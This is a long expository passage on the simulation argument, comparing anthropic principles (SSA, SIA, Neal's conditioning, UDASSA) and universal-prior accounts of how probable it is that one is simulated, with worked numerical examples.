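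Carlsmith illustrates the same problem with an office worker who has never known the official scientists to be wrong. The scientists announce that the government will one day run a billion ancestor simulations, and that nobody in them will have the same books on their shelves as the worker. If the worker believes the whole announcement, they should conclude that almost everyone like them is simulated but that they aren't. On Bostrom's argument, the worker should believe the claim about the simulations and doubt the claim about the books, though both come from the same source.

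One reply is that the argument still works, since either our evidence about computing is sound and Bostrom's list holds, or the evidence is unsound because we are simulated. Birch accepts that this produces a weaker list, with "I am simulated" as a fourth option, but denies that it tells us what our credence should be. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the stretch of DNA, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It isn't clear why you should then be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

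The reply succeeds in the following example. There are two possible worlds. In the first, computing is cheap, ten people are simulated for every one who isn't, and everybody sees evidence that computing is cheap. In the second, computing is expensive, and only a few simulated people, misled by their simulators, see evidence that it is cheap. Anyone who sees such evidence is either in the first world, with a 10/11 chance of being simulated, or in the second and certainly simulated. Their credence that they are simulated should therefore be at least 10/11, whichever world is more likely.

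But the 10/11 figure depends on what simulators in the world with cheap computing show people. If only one in ten of their simulated people sees evidence of cheap computing, as many unsimulated people as simulated ones see it, and the probability falls to one half. Birch sees no reason to assume that simulators would be honest about physics, so the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is not enough to determine the right probability.

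Perhaps the computers we see at least set a minimum for the power of real ones, since a simulated computer has to run on a real one. Birch answers that the simulators don't have to run a planet-sized computer to convince us that one is possible. They only have to give one observer the experience of seeing evidence for it.

The problem doesn't arise for Elga's duplicates, because they share all their evidence. Dr. Evil can be unsure which of the two he is and still trust physics. But suppose you know that a brain in a vat has exactly your experiences except for the colour of bananas. If you might be that brain, you can no longer be sure what colour bananas are. Likewise, if simulators may change the laws of physics, people who might be simulated can't fully trust their estimates of computing power.

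### The cost of a simulated world

Some physicists argue that such simulations are impossible. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) considers simulations of the whole visible universe, of the Earth alone, and of the Earth at a low resolution that still matches observations of high-energy neutrinos. It finds that the energy or power required in every case is physically impossible or astronomically large.

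Bekenstein's bound limits the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For the Earth, the limit is about 10^75 bits. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at the temperature of deep space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, takes at least 2.6 × 10^(-23) joules. At that minimum, erasing all 10^75 bits once would take about 2.6 × 10^52 joules, equivalent to the energy in the mass of about 140,000 suns.

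Bostrom's simulators would need far less energy. If each of 10^36 operations erased a single bit at the same theoretical minimum, simulating all of human history would take about 2.6 × 10^13 joules, which a large power station produces in seven hours. This figure is so much lower because it mainly covers human brains, while the other covers the entire physical state of the Earth. Vazza's low-resolution case is meant to narrow the gap, since neutrino detectors probe the world in very fine detail. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the simulators only have to produce the detectors' readings. But those readings would still have to agree with everything else that people check, and nobody knows how much computing that would take.

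Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. An accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, objects that Vazza has shown only that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one. This objection works as a defence of the simulation hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify the simulators' physics.

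It helps Bostrom's argument much less, because that argument estimates N from the physics we know. If Vazza is right about universes like ours, N is roughly zero for civilisations in them, so the formula gives a simulated fraction of roughly zero. We have no estimate of N for universes with other laws. The simulation hypothesis would still be possible, but we couldn't get a probability for it by counting the simulations that civilisations like ours would run.

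Faizal and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, conclude that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. They start from results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, any consistent system of axioms that a computer can list leaves some truths unprovable if it is strong enough for arithmetic. They infer that a complete account of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, and therefore that no computer could reproduce our universe.

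*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that they confuse what one can prove about a process with what a computer can run. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game step by step. Even if physics contains something uncomputable, simulators who take shortcuts would only have to reproduce what people observe.

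### Doing without the computing estimates

Carlsmith answers Birch by dropping the claims about computing power. Arguments that rely on such claims, as Bostrom's seems to, are "Type 1". A "Type 2" argument relies only on the constraint that you can't give any significant probability to a world in which almost everyone like you is simulated but you aren't. The people "like you" can be any group you know you belong to, as long as the rest of your evidence is equally likely for its simulated and unsimulated members.

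For example, if you give 20% probability to a world with 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, you can give at most a millionth of that 20%, or one in five million, to being unsimulated in that world. With ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, the limit is about 1.8%.

Carlsmith argues that the constraint also rules out confidently believing you are an unsimulated human in a world where most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated squid-people. Your lack of tentacles may be no more relevant than the number on your hand in the white room, because the unsimulated people could equally have been the squid-people.

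A Type 2 argument avoids Birch's objection, but Weatherson's remains, because you still have to judge whether the rest of the evidence is neutral. The constraint also doesn't determine how probable it is that you are simulated. Someone who assigns 0.1% probability to worlds full of simulations, and the rest to worlds with none, can satisfy it and be 99.9% confident that they are not simulated.

Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation expectation* that a small chance of a vast number of simulations can nevertheless be decisive. If a world has R simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, your credence in being simulated there should be R times your credence in being unsimulated there. Adding this up over all the worlds you consider possible gives

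odds of being simulated = the average of R that you would expect if you were unsimulated

Suppose that, conditional on being unsimulated, you give a 1% chance to there being a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one, and a 99% chance to there being none. The expected ratio R is then ten million, so the odds that you are simulated are ten million to one.

Carlsmith doesn't think we have to accept this. You could instead assign a 1% probability to your world being full of simulations without assuming that you are unsimulated, which makes your credence in being simulated just under 1%. But if you then assume you are unsimulated, the chance that your world is full of simulations drops to about one in a hundred billion. An unsimulated person would then have to be almost certain that nobody will ever run simulations on that scale, even while watching engineers prepare to start them.

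Both sets of credences satisfy Carlsmith's constraint, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of adjusting your credences to satisfy it. The 1% could be your overall credence or your credence conditional on being unsimulated. Which it should be depends partly on whether containing more observers like you makes a world more probable. The main anthropic principles, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), differ on this.

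## How do anthropic principles change that probability?

Anthropic principles are rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist and see what you see. Most statistics can do without them because, as *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) points out, the observer in a textbook experiment exists before it starts and will exist however it turns out. Simulations are different because the number of observers depends on whether anyone runs them, which is the question at issue.

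*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) uses "observer" for any physical entity that can record and use information. A machine that only makes predictions would qualify, even if it isn't conscious.

### Two ways of counting

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) both start from prior probabilities for the different ways the world might be. Under SSA, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of. SSA doesn't specify this group, which might be all humans, all conscious beings, or only observers with exactly your evidence. Under SIA, you weight each possible world's prior probability by the number of observers in your situation that it contains.

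Carlsmith writes both as formulas. For any world, let n be the number of observers who have your evidence, and r the number in your reference class.

SSA: new weight = prior probability × n / r

SIA: new weight = prior probability × n

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives probabilities. Both principles then split each world's probability equally among its n observers, following the indifference principle.

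Leaving the prior alone and doing only the last step can give the wrong answer, as an example from Carlsmith shows. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and the other nine get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red ones. You find yourself in a red jacket. That was ten times as likely on tails, so you should now put tails at 10/11, but leaving the prior alone would keep it at 1/2. SSA and SIA both give 10/11, though they can give different answers when the worlds contain different numbers of observers.

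Carlsmith also tells a story for each principle. Under SSA, you were going to exist in any world that has someone with your evidence, and only your place in it is random. Under SIA, you are one of countless possible people in a hat, and you are more likely to be drawn in a world where more people are drawn. Carlsmith finds neither story satisfying, but prefers SIA for its results.

### One observer or a thousand

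Suppose World A has a single observer, who is real. World B has one real observer and 999 simulated ones, and all 1,000 have the same evidence. Each world has a prior probability of 1/2, and the reference class is everyone in the world. If you have this evidence, how likely is it that you are simulated?

Under SSA, the weights are

World A: 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2

World B: 1/2 × 1,000/1,000 = 1/2

The odds stay even, because everyone in either world has your evidence. In World B, 999 of the 1,000 observers are simulated, so the chance that you are simulated is

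1/2 × 999/1,000 = 0.4995, or 49.95%

Under SIA, the weights are

World A: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2

World B: 1/2 × 1,000 = 500

World B now has a probability of 500/500.5, which is 1,000/1,001. The chance that you are simulated is

1,000/1,001 × 999/1,000 = 999/1,001, or about 99.8%

Suppose the prior probability of World B is p instead of 1/2. Under SSA, the chance of being simulated is 0.999 × p. Under SIA, the real observer in World A has weight 1 - p and the one in World B has weight p, for a total of 1. The simulated observers have a total weight of 999 × p, so the odds of being simulated are 999 × p to 1.

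| Prior on World B | Chance of being simulated under SSA | Chance of being simulated under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 0.999% | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0999% | 50.0% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Under SSA with this reference class, your probability of being simulated never exceeds your prior probability of World B. Under SIA, it falls below half only if that prior is less than 1 in 999.

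The reference class can matter as much as the prior. Suppose the prior odds are even again, and each world also contains a million real observers whose evidence is nothing like yours. If you leave them out of the reference class, SSA still gives a 49.95% chance that you are simulated. If you include them, the weights are 1/2 × 1/1,000,001 for World A and 1/2 × 1,000/1,001,000 for World B. Evidence like yours is now rare in both worlds, but about a thousand times rarer in World A, so the chance that you are simulated rises to about 99.8%.

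Suppose instead that the only extra observers are 9,000 simulated ones in World B, again with different evidence. If they count, World B has a weight of 1/2 × 1,000/10,000, or 1/20, compared with 1/2 for World A. World B's probability then falls to 1/11, and the chance that you are simulated falls to about 9.1%. SIA puts that chance at 99.8% in all these cases, since r doesn't appear in its formula.

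### Why Kipping's answer stays below 50%

The astronomer David Kipping reached a figure just under one half by another route. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, compares the hypothesis that somebody runs simulations of conscious beings with the hypothesis that nobody does, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The method is Bayesian model averaging, which means working out the answer under each hypothesis and then averaging the answers, weighted by how probable the hypotheses are. If there are N simulated realities and one real one, the chance of being in the real one is

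1/2 × 1/(N + 1) + 1/2 × 1

With N = 999, the probability of not being simulated is 50.05%, so the probability of being simulated is 49.95%, the same as under SSA. It stays below half however large N becomes.

This result depends on Kipping setting the probability of finding oneself in some reality at 1 under both hypotheses, so that existing is no evidence for either. Kipping instead credits the Bayesian treatment for the difference from the usual near-certainty, which comes from counting simulations. But a Bayesian calculation can also use SIA, and then existing would favour the simulation hypothesis by N + 1 to 1. Kipping also calls one half the most generous figure anyone could assign, but that depends on the even prior. Someone who began 90% confident that simulations exist would get 89.9% from the same calculation.

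According to Kipping, the probability would change greatly if we started to run such simulations ourselves, since that would refute the hypothesis that nobody does. Suppose the real civilisation runs 100 simulations, and people in each of those run 100 more, in which nobody runs any. That makes 10,101 realities, of which 101 contain simulations. Only one of those 101 is real, so anyone who sees simulations running has a 1 in 101 chance of being real.

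Thomas uses the same numbers to warn against this conclusion. About 99% of those realities contain no simulations, so seeing simulations could be evidence that you are not simulated. In World B, if none of the 999 simulated observers can run simulations, anyone who sees simulations running must be the real observer. So whether running simulations should worry us depends on how often simulated people also run them.

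### What you should expect if you are real

Thomas's own argument is compatible with both principles. It shows that your odds of being simulated are at least the ratio of simulated to real people you would expect if you were real. The odds could be higher if some possible worlds contained only simulated people. World A and World B each contain a real observer, so here the odds equal the expected ratio. That ratio is 0 in World A and 999 in World B, so the odds depend on how probable World B is given that you are real.

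Under SIA, the real observers in the two worlds have equal weight, so the probability that a real observer is in World B is 1/2. The expected ratio is then 499.5, which again makes the chance of being simulated 99.8%. Under SSA, you have a 1/2 chance of being the real observer in World A and a 1/2,000 chance of being the real observer in World B, so that probability falls to 1/1,001. The expected ratio is then 999/1,001, which again makes the chance of being simulated 49.95%.

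However, Thomas wants to estimate the expected ratio by assuming that we are real and taking at face value the ordinary evidence about computing power and what our descendants might do with it. If that evidence doesn't favour either world, this gives the SIA result. To get the SSA figure, a real person would have to be a thousand times less confident of World B than the evidence alone supports.

Thomas also uses a reference class, such as people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. It is harmless because the class is chosen for convenience, and the argument works if any such group meets its conditions. Finding one is difficult because a vast and mostly lifeless universe like ours may be a nonsim sign in Chalmers's sense. If the group includes only people in such universes, it may contain few simulated people. If it also includes everyone else, the emptiness of our universe is further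 evidence that we are not simulated. One reply is that we only have evidence that the universe looks vast and lifeless, and simulating that appearance takes much less computation than simulating such a universe.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes using neither principle. Instead, you condition on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that you are that person.

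Suppose each observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. The chance that somebody has them is about ε in World A and 1,000 × ε in World B. World B therefore becomes a thousand times more probable than World A, and splitting World B's probability equally among its observers gives a 99.8% chance that you are in a simulation, as under SIA.

This assumes that the simulated people resemble the real one in general but differ in their details. If they are exact duplicates, they don't make World B more likely, because the real observer's memories exist in both worlds. The probability of World B stays at 1/2, and the chance of being simulated is 49.95%. Exact duplicates are easy to make when the observer is a computer program, because simulators can run it 999 times on identical data. But if each run also displayed a long random serial number, Neal's method would give 99.8% again,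 and it is hard to see why an irrelevant number should matter so much.

Neal avoids duplicates by considering only universes too small to be likely to contain them. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, call this restriction unreasonable, because physicists take much larger universes seriously. They imagine two theories of a vast universe that disagree about a physical constant. On the first theory, 1 in 20 people who measure the constant get 34.31, compared with 1 in 1,000 on the second. If you measure it and get 34.31, that should strongly favour the first theory. But in a large enough universe, both theories make it nearly certain that someone with your exact memories gets that reading, so under Neal's method you learn almost nothing about which theory is true.

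In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose adding SSA to Neal's method. They multiply the chance that someone with your memories exists by the chance that a random draw would pick that person. In World B the product is 1,000 × ε × 1/1,000 = ε, the same as in World A, so the worlds stay at even odds and the chance of being simulated is 49.95%.

### Doomsday and the choice of reference class

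The best-known objection to SSA is that it leads to the Doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that ordinary evidence makes two futures equally likely, one in which 200 billion humans ever live and one in which 200 trillion do. If you are a random human, your chance of having exactly your place in the birth order is a thousand times higher in the first. So that fact alone should make you 99.9% sure that only 200 billion humans will ever live. SIA cancels this shift by first making the larger future a thousand times more probable.

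Neal finds the conclusion absurd. Brewer and colleagues accept it as a mild correction that strong independent evidence can resist.

The same reasoning applies to events that haven't happened yet. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and under SSA you can become confident that the boulder will swerve just by resolving to create a huge number of observers if it doesn't. Similarly, if you know you are real and will create 999 simulated people in your reference class only if a fair coin lands tails, SSA makes you 99.9% sure of heads before the toss.

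Dorr and Arntzenius accept a result of this kind. In an example of Bostrom's, a machine creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the machine fills 99 more cells. You begin with even odds on the coin, and then learn that you are in cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed tails but had only a 1% chance if it landed heads, so your probability for heads drops to 1/101. The only plausible way to end up at 1/2 is to start out nearly certain of heads because heads creates more people. SIA requires this, and Dorr and Arntzenius think it is worse than accepting the drop to 1/101.

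The reference class is harder to defend. Bostrom compares choosing one to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world, so it shouldn't affect them.

Neal also shows that some choices of reference class lead to disagreements that no exchange of information can settle. Suppose there are ten humans, each with a robot companion, and two theories that start out equally likely. On one there are ten robots in total, and on the other there are a thousand. Humans who compare themselves only with humans would have a companion on either theory, so the odds stay even. If the robots that have companions compare themselves only with robots, they would have had a 1 in 100 chance of having one on the second theory, so they favour the first by 100 to 1. The humans and robots would agree if they all included both groups in the reference class.

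Dorr and Arntzenius ask instead what counts as an observer. They consider some answers plainly wrong. If rocks counted, for example, the fact that we aren't rocks would be strong evidence that the universe contains few of them. Ruling out such answers makes the choice less arbitrary, but they doubt that there is a sharp line and would allow reasonable people to draw it in different places, just as reasonable people can differ over which theories are simpler.

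Brewer and colleagues go further and argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and uses that fact to estimate the populations of countries. If she enlarges her reference class, she only brings in another unknown fraction, such as the share of the world's people who live in the United Kingdom. Their argument may work when the fractions are unknown, but in the two-world case each hypothesis fixes all the numbers, and counting a million other observers changed the answer from 49.95% to 99.8%.

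### Lizards at Tau Ceti

The physicist Sean Carroll doubts that we should treat ourselves as random samples. In his example, two theories differ only in that one puts ten trillion intelligent lizards on a planet orbiting Tau Ceti. If we are random observers, that theory seems to predict that we would be lizards. We could then reject it because we are human, without observing Tau Ceti.

Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the lizards hardly matter if both theories also include quadrillions of observers elsewhere. If there are no other observers, they think that being human is evidence against the lizards. Our DNA uses two kinds of base pair. If we had discovered this only after hearing a theory on which nearly all human-like creatures have three or more, we would have counted it against that theory. We have known our own shape for much longer, but the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter.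 Their main reservation about SSA is that in infinite worlds, the fraction of observers who are lizards may be undefined.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the 2021 blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, agrees with Carroll about the lizards but sees no conflict with random sampling. We identify Tau Ceti by its position relative to us. A theory that puts the lizards there therefore implies that they are somewhere other than where we are, so it doesn't predict that we are lizards, however many there are.

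Schwarz's point also applies to simulations. If you read that a laboratory in Geneva is running 999 simulated people, those people are inside a computer in your own world, and you are not one of them. Thomas notes that finding a large number of simulations would hardly make it likely that you live in one of them. The two-world calculation works only because the description of World B doesn't specify which of its observers you are.

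### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom also gives an example in which SIA leads to an implausible conclusion. Two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. If an experiment then seems to refute that theory, the philosopher will blame error or fraud, since either is far more likely than the one-in-a-trillion chance that the second theory is true.

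Simulations can make this effect very large. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million but includes a trillion simulated observers with your evidence. Under SIA, the odds are about a million to one that you are among them. Azhar and colleagues object that we could give any hypothesis a high probability by adding enough observers to it. To prevent this, the prior has to fall at least as fast as the number of observers rises. Weighting observers by description length would achieve this.

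Carlsmith replies that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion, because SSA is just as presumptuous about coins that nobody has tossed. Neal accepts the conclusion only when the theories differ in how densely life is spread through the universe, but thinks the example is too fantastic to draw conclusions from when they differ in the universe's size.

Neal also describes an ordinary case in which this kind of reasoning looks sound. An experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, and every number is equally likely. If you learn that you have been recruited, 20 subjects becomes 20 times as probable as one, because a larger experiment was more likely to include you. Unlike in the anthropic case, though, you would have existed even if you had not been recruited, and the two sides dispute whether that difference matters.

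Observations may also count against SIA. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe, whereas we have found no other civilisations, so its defenders need something that limits the number of observers. However, SIA favours worlds with many observers who have our evidence, which includes an empty sky. A world with a huge number of simulated people who all see empty simulated skies would therefore fit SIA very well.

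Azhar and colleagues take a middle position, which depends on where the two worlds come from. Suppose one theory predicts a fair coin toss that produces World A or World B. In 2,000 repetitions we would expect 1,000 of each, with 1,001,000 observers in total, of whom 999,000 are simulated. The probability of being simulated is then 99.8%, and they argue that people who reason this way will be right most often. But if World A and World B are rival theories, they don't consider a theory more likely because it contains more observers, so the odds between the theories stay even and the probability of being simulated is 49.95%.

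We can't always tell which case we are in. Whether our descendants run simulations might be a matter of chance, or it might depend on which of two theories of human motivation is true. We could even combine two rival theories into one in which a coin toss decides between them.

### Where the principles agree

If you learn that World B is actual, but not which of its observers you are, then SSA, SIA, Kipping's method and Thomas's argument all give a 999 in 1,000 chance that you are simulated. Neal's method doesn't address which observer you are, so it needs the indifference principle to give the same answer. The main dissenters either reject indifference, as Weatherson does, or think that a real person has better evidence than a simulated one.

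The principles differ over how probable World B is before you learn this. If you start from even odds and count everyone in each world, World B's probability is 1/2 under SSA and 1,000/1,001 under SIA.

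## How much weight does the universal prior give to simulations?

The universal prior weights programs by their length, whereas SSA and SIA count observers. A simulation hypothesis therefore gets a lot of weight if a short program can express it. Simulators might try to make their simulations easy to find, but we assume for now that they have no interest in influencing anyone.

### What it takes to locate an observer

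Hutter further divides the universe and the pointer into the starting conditions, the laws, the observer's location, what the observer can perceive, and any random events. Hutter would choose the hypothesis with the shortest total description that fits the data, whereas the universal prior keeps every hypothesis that fits.

A program needs only about 111 bits to pick out one person in the universe, about what a computer uses to store 14 letters of text. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed. If the program sorts them by the date they formed, it can pick out the Sun with about 75 bits. It needs another 3 bits to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more to pick out one person from seven billion.

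Hutter uses these figures to explain why it made sense for science to adopt larger and larger models of the universe. An Earth-centred model of the planets describes what astronomers see fairly directly. A Sun-centred model needs a longer pointer, because the program has to convert the planets' paths into the view from Earth, but it is still better if its laws save more bits than the conversion adds. Likewise, a simulation hypothesis needs a pointer that locates a computer in a larger world, which is worthwhile only if that world is simple enough to make up for any extra length.

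The 111 bits don't include the instructions for recognising a star or a person, and the laws of physics take far more bits to specify. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Our universe would then take between 16,000 and 160,000 bits to specify.

### Dai's sum

The computer engineer Wei Dai has applied this accounting to simulations, in a comment that Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes at length. Writing K for description length, the real data stream costs

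K(laws) + K(our starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to us)

and a simulated copy of it costs

K(laws) + K(the simulators' starting conditions, given the laws) + K(pointer to the simulation)

Dai assumes that both universes have the same deterministic laws, so the first term cancels. The program doesn't have to describe the simulators or their computers, because these develop from the starting conditions, just as we did. Dai concludes that the two totals could be nearly equal. That conclusion also requires civilisations at our stage to be fairly likely to go on to run simulations. If hardly any do, the starting conditions that lead to simulators will have much less total weight than those that lead to civilisations like ours.

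Small differences matter a great deal here. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Universe | Pointer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stream | 500 bits | 300 bits | 800 bits |
| Simulated stream | 520 bits | 270 bits | 790 bits |

The simulators' universe takes 20 more bits to describe, but the pointer into it is 30 bits shorter. The simulation's total description is therefore 10 bits shorter, which makes it 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as the real stream. If these were the only two hypotheses, the predictor would be 99.9% confident that its data were simulated. But if the pointer to the simulation needed 290 bits instead of 270, a difference of less than three letters of text, the odds would reverse and the probability of a simulation would fall to 0.1%.

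Nobody can compute such differences, for the same reason that nobody can compute the universal prior. Estimates are also far too coarse, since Hutter's two guesses for known physics differ by 144,000 bits. Dai removes that uncertainty only by assuming shared laws, and choosing another universal machine could still change the result by a hundred bits.

Random events usually don't favor either side. The extra bit for each coin toss also applies to simulators who toss their own coins, because their results have to match ours. They could instead use a short program that generates random-looking numbers, but any given program would have only a 1 in 2^1,000 chance of matching 1,000 of our tosses. Schmidhuber suspects that all physical randomness comes from some short program. If so, our universe has that short description even without simulators.

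Wyeth lists further conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple, yet offer a great deal of computing power. Intelligent life has to evolve there unaided, because if the program had to include a description of intelligence, a simpler program could use that description to find us directly. Life also has to evolve fairly early, since the pointer has to specify a time and most very late times take many bits to write down. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations before they included it.

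Wyeth also argues that the simulation's lead can't be very large. If a simple universe fills up with intelligent life, a program could run it to get a working definition of intelligence, then use that definition to find the intelligent observers in our universe. The direct hypothesis can therefore use the simulators' universe as a search tool, which adds the length of that universe's description to its own. The argument is rough, and a lead that is small compared with the length of a universe's description could still be 10 or 50 bits.

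### Reading data out of a computer

The forum post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), where SI stands for Solomonoff induction, divides a pointer into a location and a "bridge", a rule that turns whatever is at that location into an observer's experience. The post sets out an argument that the bridge is longer if experience depends on computation than if it depends directly on something physical, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. A rule for reading a computation has to interpret electrical components as logic gates, patterns of gates as machine code, and machine code as a program, and each layer adds bits.

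If this is right, it counts against simulated people, whose experiences would exist only as computations. The post questions this and suggests that there is probably a simple general rule for when a physical system carries out a given computation. But nobody has found such a rule, and it might be impossible to compute.

The argument is weaker for a machine predictor, because its real data are already in a computer's memory. Simulating the stream adds a second computer around the first, which should make the stream harder to read. But the simulators might save a copy of the stream in a plain file, which could be easier to read than our own hardware.

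### Do a trillion copies count a trillion times?

Dai imagines that the simulators run a trillion copies of our world. Each copy has about the same weight as the original, so together they far outweigh it. A reply under the post, apparently Wyeth's, denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.

If a trillion (about 2^40) programs of equal length all produce the data, together they have about the same weight as one program that is 40 bits shorter. But a program that singles out one of a trillion copies may need 40 extra bits to specify which one, and this would cancel the gain.

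Which effect is larger depends on how the pointers work. Suppose a pointer finds the simulated stream by giving directions to the simulators' computer centre, which takes 270 bits. If the simulators run only one simulation, those directions are enough. If they run a trillion, each pointer also needs a 40-bit serial number, which brings it to 310 bits. Together, the trillion pointers have the same weight as one 270-bit pointer, so the extra copies add no weight.

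The other way is to give a location without directions. If each universe has 2^300 possible locations, specifying one takes 300 bits. A single copy found this way has much less weight than one found by directions. But each further copy adds another 300-bit pointer, and a trillion of these have the same total weight as one 260-bit pointer. The odds favoring the simulation over the real stream then rise from about 1,000 to 1 to about a million to 1.

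The universal prior includes both kinds of pointer. With these figures, the number of copies makes little difference to the weight until it reaches about a billion (2^30). Above that, the weight rises in proportion to the number of copies. So Dai could be right about a universe with very many copies, and Wyeth about one in which a few simulations are easy to find.

Under the universal prior, copies can add only a limited amount of weight, whereas SIA sets no such limit. The weight of a set of pointers is the chance that random coin flips will spell out one of them, which can't exceed 1. So however many copies there are, they can at most cancel the penalty for the pointer's length. They can't reduce the penalty for describing the universe, which takes 520 bits in the example.

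### Infinite worlds and UDASSA

In the late 1990s, Dai was also the first to propose using the universal prior as a complete anthropic principle, but has since abandoned the idea. It is called UDASSA, for the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) plus the absolute self-sampling assumption. Under UDASSA, your probability of being a particular observer at a particular moment depends on the length of the shortest program that computes a universe and extracts that observer's experience from it. Two people in the same world with identical experiences can therefore have different probabilities.

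UDASSA's main attraction is that it can handle infinite worlds. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates people called Joe in numbered rooms, a million if it lands heads and infinitely many if it lands tails. Under SIA, each Joe becomes certain of tails, but then can't divide his probability equally among the rooms, because the shares would add up to infinity if each were above zero and to zero if each were zero.

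Carlsmith, who finds UDASSA interesting but unconvincing, illustrates how it avoids this with an example in which each extra binary digit in a program divides its weight by three, and the shortest way to point to a Joe is to give his room number. In the infinite world, room 1 then gets a third of the probability, rooms 2 and 3 get a ninth each, and room 10 (1010 in binary) gets 1/81. Each extra digit doubles the number of rooms but divides the weight of each by three, so the weights of the infinitely many rooms add up to 1. The first million rooms have more than 99.9% of the total. The infinitely many extra people therefore have little effect on the Joes' odds for the coin, which stay close to even.

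Carlsmith objects that the number on a door has nothing to do with how likely you are to be the person behind it. Suppose you wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other awakening. By the same rule, you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. You should therefore accept a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, since its expected gain is $5. But you will accept it both times and lose $40 overall.

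Defenders can reply that the shortest pointer surely won't use door numbers, and that a better one might give a modest number of people almost equal weight. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect this, since telling many people apart has to take extra bits. If the differences in weight were small, UDASSA would also lose some of its protection against the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning.

Nobody knows what the shortest pointer is, and Carlsmith thinks this leaves us almost clueless about what UDASSA implies. A pointer that picks at random from a group of observers would give results like SSA's, while one that picks at random from places would give results more like SIA's. The shortest program might not divide neatly into a universe and a pointer, because it could use some of the same bits for both. Carlsmith also wonders why the data should come from an observer, when a quark seems much easier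 to specify in the language of physics.

How the prior weights simulations affects what counts as a copy. Paul Christiano, who has defended UDASSA, considers a computer whose parts are two atoms thick. A pointer to either layer of atoms will find the same simulation. Splitting the computer into two, each one atom thick, doesn't change the number of pointers, so the total weight stays the same. On this view, a simulation's weight depends on how much hardware it runs on, regardless of how many separate machines there are. Carlsmith replies that this assumes pointers select groups of atoms, and that it would mean simulated people should pay a lot to move to thicker wires, even though they would notice no difference.

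These objections are strong reasons for a person not to adopt UDASSA. They matter less for a predictor that uses the universal prior, because it would favour data streams that are easy to locate whether or not that is reasonable. But we don't know the shortest pointer, so the predictor's behaviour is just as hard to predict.

### Weighted head counts

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, adds the cost of pointers to Bostrom's argument. Let S be the number of simulated human mind-states in history, where a mind-state is a snapshot of the activity in a brain, and let R be the number of real ones. Let s and r be the average weights of the programs that extract a simulated or a real mind-state from a complete record of the universe. Then

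probability of being simulated = (S × s) / (S × s + R × r)

The simulators' computers are in the same universe as the real humans, so the length of the universe's description cancels out. If s and r are equal, the comparison comes down to counting simulated and real humans, as in Bostrom's argument. Leuenberger sees no reason to expect them to be equal, because reading a mind from a brain is so different from reading one from a processor.

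For example, suppose there are a trillion simulated mind-states for every real one, but a simulated one takes 50 more bits to extract. The odds of being simulated are then 10^12 × 2^(-50), or about 0.0009. Leuenberger calls Bostrom's three alternatives a false trilemma because there could be vast numbers of simulated people and you would still probably be real. If simulated minds were easier to extract than real ones, the correction would instead raise the probability that you are simulated.

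Whether this improves on Bostrom depends on whether hardware should affect your credence. Someone who accepts the bland indifference principle will count a simulated person with evidence like yours as much as a real one, however hard it is to find them in a record of the universe. Carlsmith's objection to the door numbers applies here too.

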